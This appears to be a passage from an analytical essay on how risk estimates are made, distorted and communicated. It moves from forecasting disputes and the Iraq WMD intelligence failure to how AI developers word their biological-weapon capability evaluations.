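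The two groups also gave fairly similar estimates for several specific routes to disaster, including laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, or that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with its parts. Such a failure would be a mistake in reasoning and wouldn't require a motive.

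The superforecasters may be the ones who are wrong. They earned their reputations mainly on questions that resolved soon, and Williams leaves open whether their skill carries over to longer periods. A habit of expecting little change often works on short-term questions but could lead forecasters to underestimate a new danger. Events won't settle the matter, because humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving until 2100 even if the experts are right, and if it doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

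Specialists disagree just as sharply among themselves. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. When two people share a model, a reader can at least find the inputs they disagree on and look for evidence about them. Nobody can trace the disagreement on the tournament's extinction questions in the same way, because the organizers did not ask for written reasons on those questions in case the discussion spread dangerous information.

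### Who gains from each error

When there are no outcomes to check an estimate against, people often judge it by its author's motives. In the debate over AI and biology, nearly everyone has motives both to overstate the risk and to understate it.

An AI company that declares its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay a release and invites regulation. Those are reasons to run a weak test or set a high threshold for calling the model dangerous. But a warning also signals to customers and investors that the product is powerful. It can support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and it protects the company from accusations of hiding a danger. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. That statement is compatible with any of these motives and with an honest reading of the test results.

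Researchers who find a serious danger can expect more attention, and perhaps more money, than those who find nothing. But they also risk looking foolish if a later trial finds no effect, and biologists who work with pathogens would be subject to any new restrictions. If a charity that exists to prevent pandemics mostly funds people who already think the danger is large, published estimates will tend to be too high even when every author reports what she believes. A foundation that divides its money among many causes has good reason to want accurate numbers, because money it spends on an overstated risk can't go towards a real one.

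Sceptics have incentives too. A sceptic who predicts every year that there will be no attack will nearly always be right, and may gain a reputation for good sense. Sceptics can also attract attention by contradicting an alarming consensus, and companies that want fewer rules will gladly quote them. They would probably fare worse than anyone after an attack, but one may not happen in their lifetimes.

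If someone has a motive to misstate a risk, readers have reason to examine the claim more closely, but they can't tell from the motive how far to adjust the probability estimate. When the same person has reasons to err both ways, readers may not even be able to tell whether to raise or lower it.

### How listeners discount a warning

Readers who suspect exaggeration will adjust for it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and can say anything about it without penalty. The receiver then chooses an action. Both want the action to fit the facts, but the sender wants it somewhat higher than the receiver does, and the receiver knows this.

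Suppose a threat's seriousness is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Ministers want to spend that many units on it, and their adviser wants them to spend 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the spending it wants. If ministers believed the number the adviser reported, she would report 10 more than the true one. They would learn to subtract 10, so she would add 20, and no exact figure could be credible.

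She can credibly tell them only whether the threat is above or below 30. If she says "above", ministers spend 65, the average of 30 and 100, and if she says "below", they spend 15. When the threat is exactly 30, she wants them to spend 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so she has no reason to lie about which side of the line it is on. If she wanted them to spend at least 25 units more than they would choose, she couldn't credibly tell them anything about the threat.

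Her bias does not raise average spending, which is 50 units, just as it would be if she always told the truth. But ministers often spend the wrong amount, and her expected loss is about four times what it would be if she could commit to honesty.

The model assumes that ministers know exactly how biased the adviser is. In practice they have to guess, and a wrong guess hurts honest advisers. Earlier exaggerators may have got what they wanted, but if they have led ministers to believe that experts on bioterrorism generally multiply the odds by 10, ministers will read an honest 1 percent as 0.1 percent and refuse the stockpile. An honest adviser then has to write about 9 percent to be understood as meaning 1 percent, which gives ministers more reason to discount the next expert.

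### False alarms and trust

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States turn out to be false, so they provide field evidence on how people respond to repeated false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that when an area's recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. This is probably because people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again.

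JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that people's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not track the real rate in their county, and that the real rate did not predict whether they took shelter. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Simmons and Sutter, who counted actual deaths but could not observe why people died, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people said about their own behaviour. False alarms probably damage trust somewhat, but the damage seems to vary with the place and the audience.

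The trust lost through false alarms should count in the decision about when to warn. If it doubles the harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 2, while the harm of a missed attack stays at 100, the probability of an attack needed to justify action rises from 0.99 to 1.96 percent. Ministers should then be slower to take visible and disruptive precautions on weak evidence.

Stating the probability may reduce the damage that false alarms do to an adviser's credibility. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. If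 a year passes without an attack, an adviser who said one was coming was wrong, but one who put the chance at 1 percent was not obviously wrong. However, the volunteers got feedback over many nights, and ministers deciding about an epidemic will get hardly any.

### Recording, scoring and separating roles

The simplest remedy is to record each estimate, with its date and reasons, before anyone knows the outcome. If an attack comes, investigators can see what the adviser knew and said, and they are less likely to confuse it with what seems obvious afterwards. A record also protects her from the charge that she never warned anyone. The record works best when ministers add their threshold beside her estimate. Suppose she reported 0.3 percent, they chose a threshold of 0.99 percent, and an attack followed. The attack would not show that her estimate was wrong, and any inquiry into why there was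 no stockpile would have to examine the threshold too. She would therefore have less reason to inflate her estimate to protect herself.

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score the accuracy of analysts' probability estimates. They argue that scoring would expose analysts who exaggerate a threat because they fear policymakers would otherwise overlook it. They are probably right about routine questions, but not about attacks that may never happen.

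Scores can also mislead when people know how to improve them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) recall that managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they shifted shipments and payments between years at the company's expense. Managers of analysts could likewise add easy questions or reclassify a wrong forecast as "almost right". Outsiders could prevent some of this by choosing the questions and setting the rules in advance.

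The alternative is to judge whether analysts described their sources properly, considered other explanations and made their assumptions clear. US intelligence agencies emphasise this approach. It suits rare events better because nobody has to wait for an attack, but it can become paperwork that shows only that analysts followed a procedure. An agency could use both, scoring short-term forecasts for accuracy and reviewing the reasoning behind long-term ones.

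Separating the person who estimates the risk from the person who campaigns for precautions would remove one source of pressure on the estimate. The estimator's budget should not depend on her answer, and the advocate would accept her number and argue about losses and thresholds. The people who know most about a threat have often spent years trying to prevent it, and excluding them would waste their knowledge. They can supply evidence and criticise the estimate while someone else takes responsibility for it.

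Ministers would have to state openly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and they may refuse. Tetlock and Mellers note that few politicians want to admit they would tolerate any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance would require analysts to accept unlimited false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers suggest, among other things, that agencies keep their probabilities fixed and show politicians several versions of the scores, each weighting misses and false alarms differently. Politicians who dislike the trade-off could then argue about it in public without pressing analysts for higher probabilities.

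For disputes that scores can't settle, they recommend adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds. In one of their examples, people who are 90 percent confident that China's intentions are defensive must lower that to 75 percent if its navy makes unexpectedly aggressive moves. That drop is correct if such moves are three times as likely under the opposing view. A sceptic and a worried biologist could make a similar agreement before a trial of what novices can do with an AI model, by each writing down how likely they think a given success rate is. If they wait until the results are out, each can easily say that the trial tested the wrong thing.

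Tetlock and Mellers concede that an agency has good reasons not to go first. It would reveal its own mistakes while others kept theirs hidden, its scores might look poor beside those of prediction markets, and the critics it invited in might often be right.

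## The one percent doctrine and the Iraq weapons estimates

In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney proposed a rule for acting on very unlikely threats. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but it had none. Cheney's rule concerned how to respond to a threat, whereas the agencies misjudged whether one existed, though critics often conflate the two episodes.

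### What Cheney said

The journalist Ron Suskind describes the meeting in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*. Officials told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the attacks. In a passage Suskind read for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney answered that if there was a 1 percent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build an atomic bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response." He added, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

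Cheney proposed a threshold for action. He didn't claim that the probability was higher than 1 percent or ask the CIA to say so. A 1 percent threshold is correct for someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the false alarm means questioning some scientists needlessly and the miss means a nuclear explosion in a city, the threshold should be lower still. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, grants that people sensibly act on smaller risks, for example by getting vaccinated against diseases they have much less than a 1 percent chance of catching.

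Suskind told The American Prospect that the doctrine "separates analysis from action." Decision theory also separates them, but under Cheney's rule the analyst has almost nothing left to do once someone has argued that a threat is at least 1 percent likely.

The rule also ignores how much harm a response would do and whether it would work. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm. Questioning the scientists would do 0.1 units of harm and prevent half the harm from an attack, so it is worth doing at any probability above 0.02 percent. A war would do 200 units of harm and have an even chance of preventing the attack, so it is worth fighting only above 40 percent. At 1 percent, officials should question the scientists but not go to war. Paulos makes the same point with a gambler who bets his house on rolling a 12 with two dice because the chance is almost 3 percent.

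A response can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In October 2002 the US agencies judged that Iraq would probably attempt secret attacks on American soil if the Iraqi government feared for its survival. If a war would provoke more attacks than it prevented, no estimate of the threat, however high, could justify it as a precaution.

Treating 1 percent "as a certainty" also means responding to it as if it were 90 percent. That does no harm when the only option is one cheap precaution, since anyone who would buy it at 1 percent would also buy it at 90. But in the example above, a 90 percent chance passes the threshold for war, while a 1 percent chance falls far short of it. The rule also removes the reason to gather more evidence. Paulos imagines a doctor who gives chemotherapy to a tired woman with a sore throat because there is at least a 1 percent chance she has cancer and more tests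 would take too long.

Under the rule, ministers would do nothing about AI-enabled bioterrorism at the surveyed experts' baseline of 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent they would act as if they knew an epidemic was coming, including by restricting research at great cost.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* objects that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the rule lets officials act whenever they like, without analysis. The review adds that the Bush administration plainly did not treat every such threat as a certainty. The administration must therefore have chosen among them by some criterion the rule does not include.

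According to Suskind, Cheney extended the reasoning to the chance that Saddam Hussein would build a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists. In *Panic Attack*, Judis (2006) replies that foreign policy should rest on what is likely or genuinely possible, not on whatever is conceivable. His standard is vague, because a 1 percent risk is genuinely possible, but he is right that an invasion needs much stronger grounds than a minor precaution does. A government that followed this reasoning could have invaded while admitting that Iraq probably had no such weapon, but the case Congress received in October 2002 was very different.

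### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the collective judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The estimate on Iraq stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." The National Intelligence Council's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) adds that every key part of the biological programme was active, that most of it was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological agents. The agencies judged that there was an even chance the programme included smallpox.

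President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. The table draws on its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq, which compares the estimate with what the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion.

| Programme | Stated confidence | Main basis | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High | Reports from one Iraqi émigré | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining agent, in 1991–92. There were no mobile factories. |
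| Chemical weapons | High | Satellite images of activity at depots, and gaps in Iraq's accounts of old stocks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There was no credible sign of new production. |
| Restarted nuclear programme | Moderate | Attempts to buy aluminium tubes | Iraq had not tried to restart it since 1991. The tubes were most likely for rockets. |

The émigré, a chemical engineer with the codename "Curveball", was talking to a foreign intelligence service that refused to let American officers question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable. Three other people had each provided one report about mobile factories. One of them later recanted, and another had already been exposed as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report. The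 estimate nevertheless attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

The agencies' language grew firmer over three years. In 1999 they thought Iraq was "probably continuing work" on biological agents. In December 2000 they wrote that one credible source suggested Iraq was producing them, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents, and a year later the agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had the weapons. Nearly all of Curveball's reports had arrived by September 2001, so new evidence from him explains little of the last change.

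### How analysts came to demand proof of absence

After the 1991 war, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than they had thought, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a larger biological programme than they had estimated. Iraq then obstructed inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. Given this history, analysts reasonably suspected that it was still hiding weapons. But the WMD Commission found that this suspicion became a presumption, and that analysts in effect came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

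Hardly anything could count as such evidence, because analysts explained contrary facts as Iraqi deception. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile factories had used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool them. A CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." (UNSCOM was the United Nations inspection body.)

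A search that finds nothing cannot be evidence that something is there. Suppose inspectors would find nothing 80 percent of the time if Iraq had mobile factories, and every time if it had none. Each empty search should then multiply the odds that the factories exist by 0.8, so an analyst who began at 90 percent should be down to about 49 percent after ten independent searches. Real searches are not independent, since a good hiding method could defeat them all, so the probability should have fallen more slowly, but it should not have risen. An analyst who attributes every empty search to concealment will never lower the estimate.

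The presumption also spread from biological to chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme. They changed their minds because of Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country making and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," the analyst said, using the abbreviations for chemical and biological weapons. The agencies had treated an uncertain claim as settled and based another judgement on it, like the adviser who accepts that AI already helps graduates before she calculates the risk of an attack.

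### How the caveats disappeared

On 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate, the CIA issued a public version. According to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the agencies intended it partly to meet requests from Congress, which was about to vote on the use of force.

Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two versions in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The public version dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, so that "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" became a plain statement of fact. It left out the dissents of whole agencies and added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. However, omitting the judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents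 made the public version less alarming.

The most important omission may have been the box that listed confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed biological weapons, but low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use them, whether he would attack the United States secretly, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The danger to Americans depended on those questions as much as on whether Iraq had the weapons. Even if Iraq certainly had them, the chance that it would give them to terrorists could still have been only 2 percent.

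The WMD Commission found that doubts about Curveball also failed to reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech. By then, the foreign service's representative had told CIA officers who dealt with the service that Curveball might be a fabricator, and those officers had argued about him with the agency's weapons analysts. One senior officer says he warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy shortly before the speech. Tenet recalls speaking to him by phone but denies that they discussed Curveball, and the deputy says he does not remember a warning. The Commission could not determine who was right, but it found that the criticism became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

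Britain had a similar problem. A review led by Lord Butler found in July 2004 that the language of the government's September 2002 public dossier and of Prime Minister Tony Blair may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL 2004). The dossier had omitted warnings about the limits of the evidence. Since the review, British assessments have carried a box on the front page describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of a later British inquiry. A minister who reads only that page still sees the caveats.

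### Explanations for the error

Curveball's claims explain much of the judgement about biological weapons but not the whole intelligence failure. He had nothing to do with the aluminium tubes, and other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Analysts could have discounted his claims, since they knew by April 2002 that a second foreign service doubted his reliability. The WMD Commission concluded that the error about biological weapons came "first and foremost" from strong assumptions about Iraq, which made a single unchecked source seem sufficient.

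Political pressure is harder to assess. The WMD Commission found no evidence of it, and analysts uniformly denied that it had changed their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) reports that the Senate committee blamed poor analysis, weak management and "group think", and that Butler also blamed analysts and the system. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2017) points out in *The mother of all post-mortems* that American and British agencies correctly judged Saddam's ties to terrorists to be minimal, even though their governments exaggerated the danger that he would arm them. If leaders had been able to dictate the agencies' conclusions, the agencies would presumably have reported stronger ties.

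But people can anticipate what their superiors want without receiving an order. One witness denied that anyone had pressed the Department of Energy to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball. At least one of them raised his doubts after the invasion, so the episode cannot explain the 2002 estimate, but it suggests that analysts could be punished for dissent. Jervis conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and largely stopped doing serious work. That would explain why they did not revise the estimate when inspectors returned to Iraq and found nothing.

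A third explanation is fear of another miss. The WMD Commission documents the influence of 1991 in detail, and it fits the cycle in which an agency that has missed one threat becomes too ready to announce the next. The influence of the September 2001 attacks on the analysts is less clear. Their biological estimate had begun to rise in early 2000 because of Curveball. Their chemical estimate rose after the attacks. Early in 2002 the agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent, and by October they thought it probably had 100 to 500. But the WMD Commission attributes that increase mainly to analysts misreading satellite images.

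The best evidence that the stakes affected the estimate comes from analysts who told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. The estimate did not mention this. Butler's review similarly found that British assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological programmes were sometimes worst-case, and that analysts tended to infer that the weapons existed when the evidence was ambiguous.

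Worst-case analysis made sense for military commanders. Giving soldiers protective suits they don't need is a small mistake compared with sending them unprotected into a biological attack, so a commander should issue the suits even if Iraq probably has no weapons. For members of Congress voting on whether to invade, a false alarm meant a needless war. They needed the analysts' actual probability, which the analysts could have provided while still telling commanders to prepare for the worst. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center showed that analysts could tell readers what approach they had taken. In a paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, it stated that it had been aggressive in connecting scraps of evidence.

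#### Reasonable but too certain

Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, thinks the agencies drew a reasonable conclusion from Iraq's history but held it with too much confidence. Econlib (2015) reproduces a passage on his view from Tetlock's *Superforecasting*. Jervis found correctable errors, but thought correcting them would have made the assessments "less certain" without reversing them. Brookings' *Uncertainty and WMD* similarly argues that more careful work would not have produced conclusive evidence that the weapons were absent. Many Iraqis had denied that the weapons existed, but people loyal to Saddam would have said the same either way.

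This explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for the agreement among different countries' services and is compatible with the others. The WMD Commission came close to it. It faulted the agencies for failing to see how weak their evidence was and to tell policymakers, but not for suspecting that Iraq had weapons. Jervis also warns against judging the estimates by results, writing that few people would have cared that the agencies had been too sure if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock suggests that an estimate of 60 or 70 percent might have changed votes in Congress.

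Whether an honest estimate would have changed the vote depends on the voters' thresholds. At 65 percent, a member of Congress who supported invasion only to remove the weapons should have changed his vote if he thought a needless war was more than about 1.9 times as bad as leaving them in place. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would still have voted for war. An estimate of 65 percent also implies a 35 percent chance that there were no weapons, seven times the chance implied by an estimate of 95 percent, so finding none would have been much less embarrassing.

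### The doctrine and the estimate

No inquiry has shown that Cheney's rule caused the agencies' overconfidence. He stated it at a briefing about Pakistani scientists. Analysts at several agencies wrote the estimate eleven months later, and some of their mistakes date from before he took office. The rule also would not have required a confident estimate. Someone willing to invade at 1 percent would do so whether the agencies reported 20, 65 or 95 percent, so the overstatement could change the minds only of people with higher thresholds.

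The estimate may have had little effect on the White House. According to a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, read the whole document at the time, and the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

Iraq is therefore weak evidence about how much the fear of missing threats inflates estimates in general. It is one case, several causes pushed the estimate in the same direction, and investigators chose it because the agencies had been wrong. But the analysts' account of their worst-case approach shows that the cost of missing a threat can influence an official estimate without being disclosed, and that readers making a different decision may then take the estimate as a plain statement of the evidence.

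What the politicians told the public is a closer parallel to the adviser's temptation to write 10 percent. Jervis argues that the Bush and Blair governments sincerely feared that Saddam would one day arm terrorists, but misled people about how soon it might happen. He presumes that they trusted themselves, but not the public, to weigh a distant danger properly. The adviser shows the same distrust of ministers when she expects them to ignore 1 percent. In Jervis's judgement, the public reports that the two governments pushed their agencies to produce eventually discredited intelligence with the public.

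## What "cannot rule out" asserts in AI biology assessments

AI companies usually claim less about the dangers of their models than US intelligence agencies claimed about Iraq in 2002, when they stated flatly that it had biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger safeguards for its new model Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out the need" for them. Anthropic did not claim that the model could probably help someone make a biological weapon or that an attack had become likely, though a minister might read the phrase either way.

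### Tests that start by assuming danger

A company rules out a capability by showing, to some standard of proof, that its model lacks it. If, for example, the standard is a probability below 5 percent that the model has the capability, "cannot rule out" covers every probability from 5 to 100 percent.

Estimating the probability of an attack takes a further step. In Righetti's model of lone-wolf epidemics, a 5 percent chance that AI gives graduates the help he describes implies an annual risk of about 0.19 percent, while certainty that it does implies 1.0 percent. A company could write "cannot rule out" in either case, but with a loss ratio of 100, ministers should buy the stockpile only in the second.

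Researchers who test a drug usually start by assuming that it does nothing, and they need strong evidence to claim an effect. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability starts by assuming that its model has it, and needs strong evidence to conclude otherwise. If a trial is too small to settle the question, researchers using the first approach will report no significant effect, while a company using the second will report from the same data that it cannot rule one out.

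Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed at an exercise without AI, and a company wants to rule out, at the usual 5 percent level, the possibility that its model raises this to 40 percent. Before the trial, the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model helps this much and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't help at all. The table gives rough results for trials of three sizes.

| People in each group | Chance of failing to clear a harmless model | Probability that the model helps, if the company fails to clear it |
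|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 percent | 13 percent |
| 50 | 20 percent | 35 percent |
| 200 | Under 0.1 percent | Over 99 percent |

With ten people in each group, the company will usually have to write "cannot rule out" even about a harmless model, so readers should hardly change their estimates when they see the phrase. With 200 in each group, the same words would be close to proof that the model helps. Readers therefore need to know how good the test was.

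There is still a good argument for assuming that a model is dangerous when tests cannot rule it out. Rudner would want stronger evidence for "this model is safe" than for "these belt buckles are sound", because a mistake about the model could kill people. The assumption also gives companies a reason to run better tests, since a company that runs a poor test has to pay for safeguards it may not need. It goes wrong only if someone treats the failure to clear a model as evidence that the model is dangerous, as analysts treated Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons as evidence that it still had them.

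### What Anthropic measured in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy requires a level of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below that threshold, so Anthropic has to show that a model is safe enough before using weaker protections.

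Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in the model's system card, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a new model. "Rule-out" evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" evaluations are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests were rule-out evaluations, because rule-in evaluations are much harder to run and typically need human participants. The table gives the company's main ASL-3 results for biology.

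| Test | Level set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' written plans for acquiring a bioweapon, compared with plans made using only the internet | Up to 2.8 times the score is acceptable, and 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50 percent rules the capability out, and above 80 percent rules it in | 83 percent |
| Second long virology task | Same as for the first | 72 percent |
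| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80 percent of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
| Virology troubleshooting test | Experts' average of 22.1 percent | Above it, as the previous model already was |

These results are mixed. Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task but did slightly worse than older models on the weapons questions. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

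The planning trial is the most informative because it measured what people achieved. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

The uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out. That judgment was reasonable with so few participants. Anthropic reports each average score as plus or minus 13 points but doesn't explain the figure. If it is a standard deviation among about nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

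The trial may have been unable to confirm the capability. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the baseline score of 25 percent is 125 percent. If the highest possible score was 100 percent, even perfect plans would have shown only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic could then have cleared the model or failed to clear it, but it could not have found a significant added risk, which it defined as a fivefold uplift.

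Anthropic also used judgement when it combined the tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks, where scores below 50 percent were needed to rule the capability out. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, partly because its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70.

Anthropic's response was more definite than its finding. It added AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also offered rewards for finding ways around these systems and tightened security against theft of the model. Anthropic warned that the systems would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the new protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 did not need them.

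Anthropic lowered its threshold for action but did not change its estimate, as decision theory recommends. By Righetti's figures, AI help of the kind he describes adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model gives this help, and safeguards would prevent a tenth of the resulting deaths. The safeguards would then save 60 lives a year on average. At about $8 million per life, they would be worth adding if they cost less than $480 million a year. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the true share would be smaller if attackers could switch to an unguarded model.

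Some of the public statements were looser. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." This is still a weak claim, since many improbable things might be possible, but Kaplan presents it as a result of modelling, whereas the company reported only that it could not rule out the risk. The post then says that evaluators "found it may be able to assist novices", which makes the failure to rule out the risk sound like a positive finding.

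Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published four months after the release, is clearer. It puts AI-enabled biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", though it doesn't say how low the probability is, and it acknowledges that people inside the company disagree about the size of the risk.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and later Claude models

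OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat. In June 2025, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* forecast that OpenAI's coming models would reach this level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It said that "given the stakes" it wanted to prepare early and would not wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

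OpenAI, like Anthropic, lets the stakes affect its safeguards. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help. But "High" sounds like a measurement, and a reader who sees the word in a summary can't tell whether OpenAI had found the capability or had only decided to act as if it existed.

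No single test determines the label, either. In June 2025 the company still placed o3 below High, although the model had matched top virologists at troubleshooting.

Google DeepMind's evidence was weaker because it relied more on benchmarks, which are automatically graded question sets. Ho and Berg counted about 80 percent of its biology evaluations as benchmarks, compared with about 50 percent at OpenAI and 40 percent at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets an "alert threshold" below the capability level it is worried about, so that the company can respond before a model reaches that level. A model that reaches the alert threshold is close enough to that level to need attention, but again has not been found to be dangerous.

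Trials with human participants were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though OpenAI had run one with an older model, GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the year's decisions in the same cautious terms, saying that several developers had added safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

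Anthropic's wording has since moved towards positive claims. In 2026 it began using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed". "Likely" implies a probability above one half, a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out".

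The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses different wording. Anthropic says it will "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2 capabilities. Both parts of that statement describe decisions, which are compatible with almost any probability that the model has the capabilities. This matters more for CB-2, because if Anthropic is wrong to treat the model as unable to help with novel weapons, it has missed a real danger. Readers would want to know whether Anthropic thinks the chance of that mistake is 1 percent or 30 percent.

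The change from "cannot rule out" to "likely" is not by itself evidence of an inflated estimate, because models improved a great deal that year. The estimate would be inflated if the company had grown more confident only because it had repeated the earlier warning. Outsiders can't easily check this, because newer models score near the top of many of the tests, so the results no longer distinguish one model from another. The same summary says that, for this reason, Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remain low "involves judgment calls."

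Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and now promises regular Risk Reports "that quantify risk across all our deployed models." If the reports give probabilities, ministers could learn much more from them than whether a model is above or below a threshold.

### What novices achieved in the laboratory

Active Site's trial is the best public test of whether the dangers suggested by written exams carry over to a laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants in the LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which materials and equipment to use for a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus.

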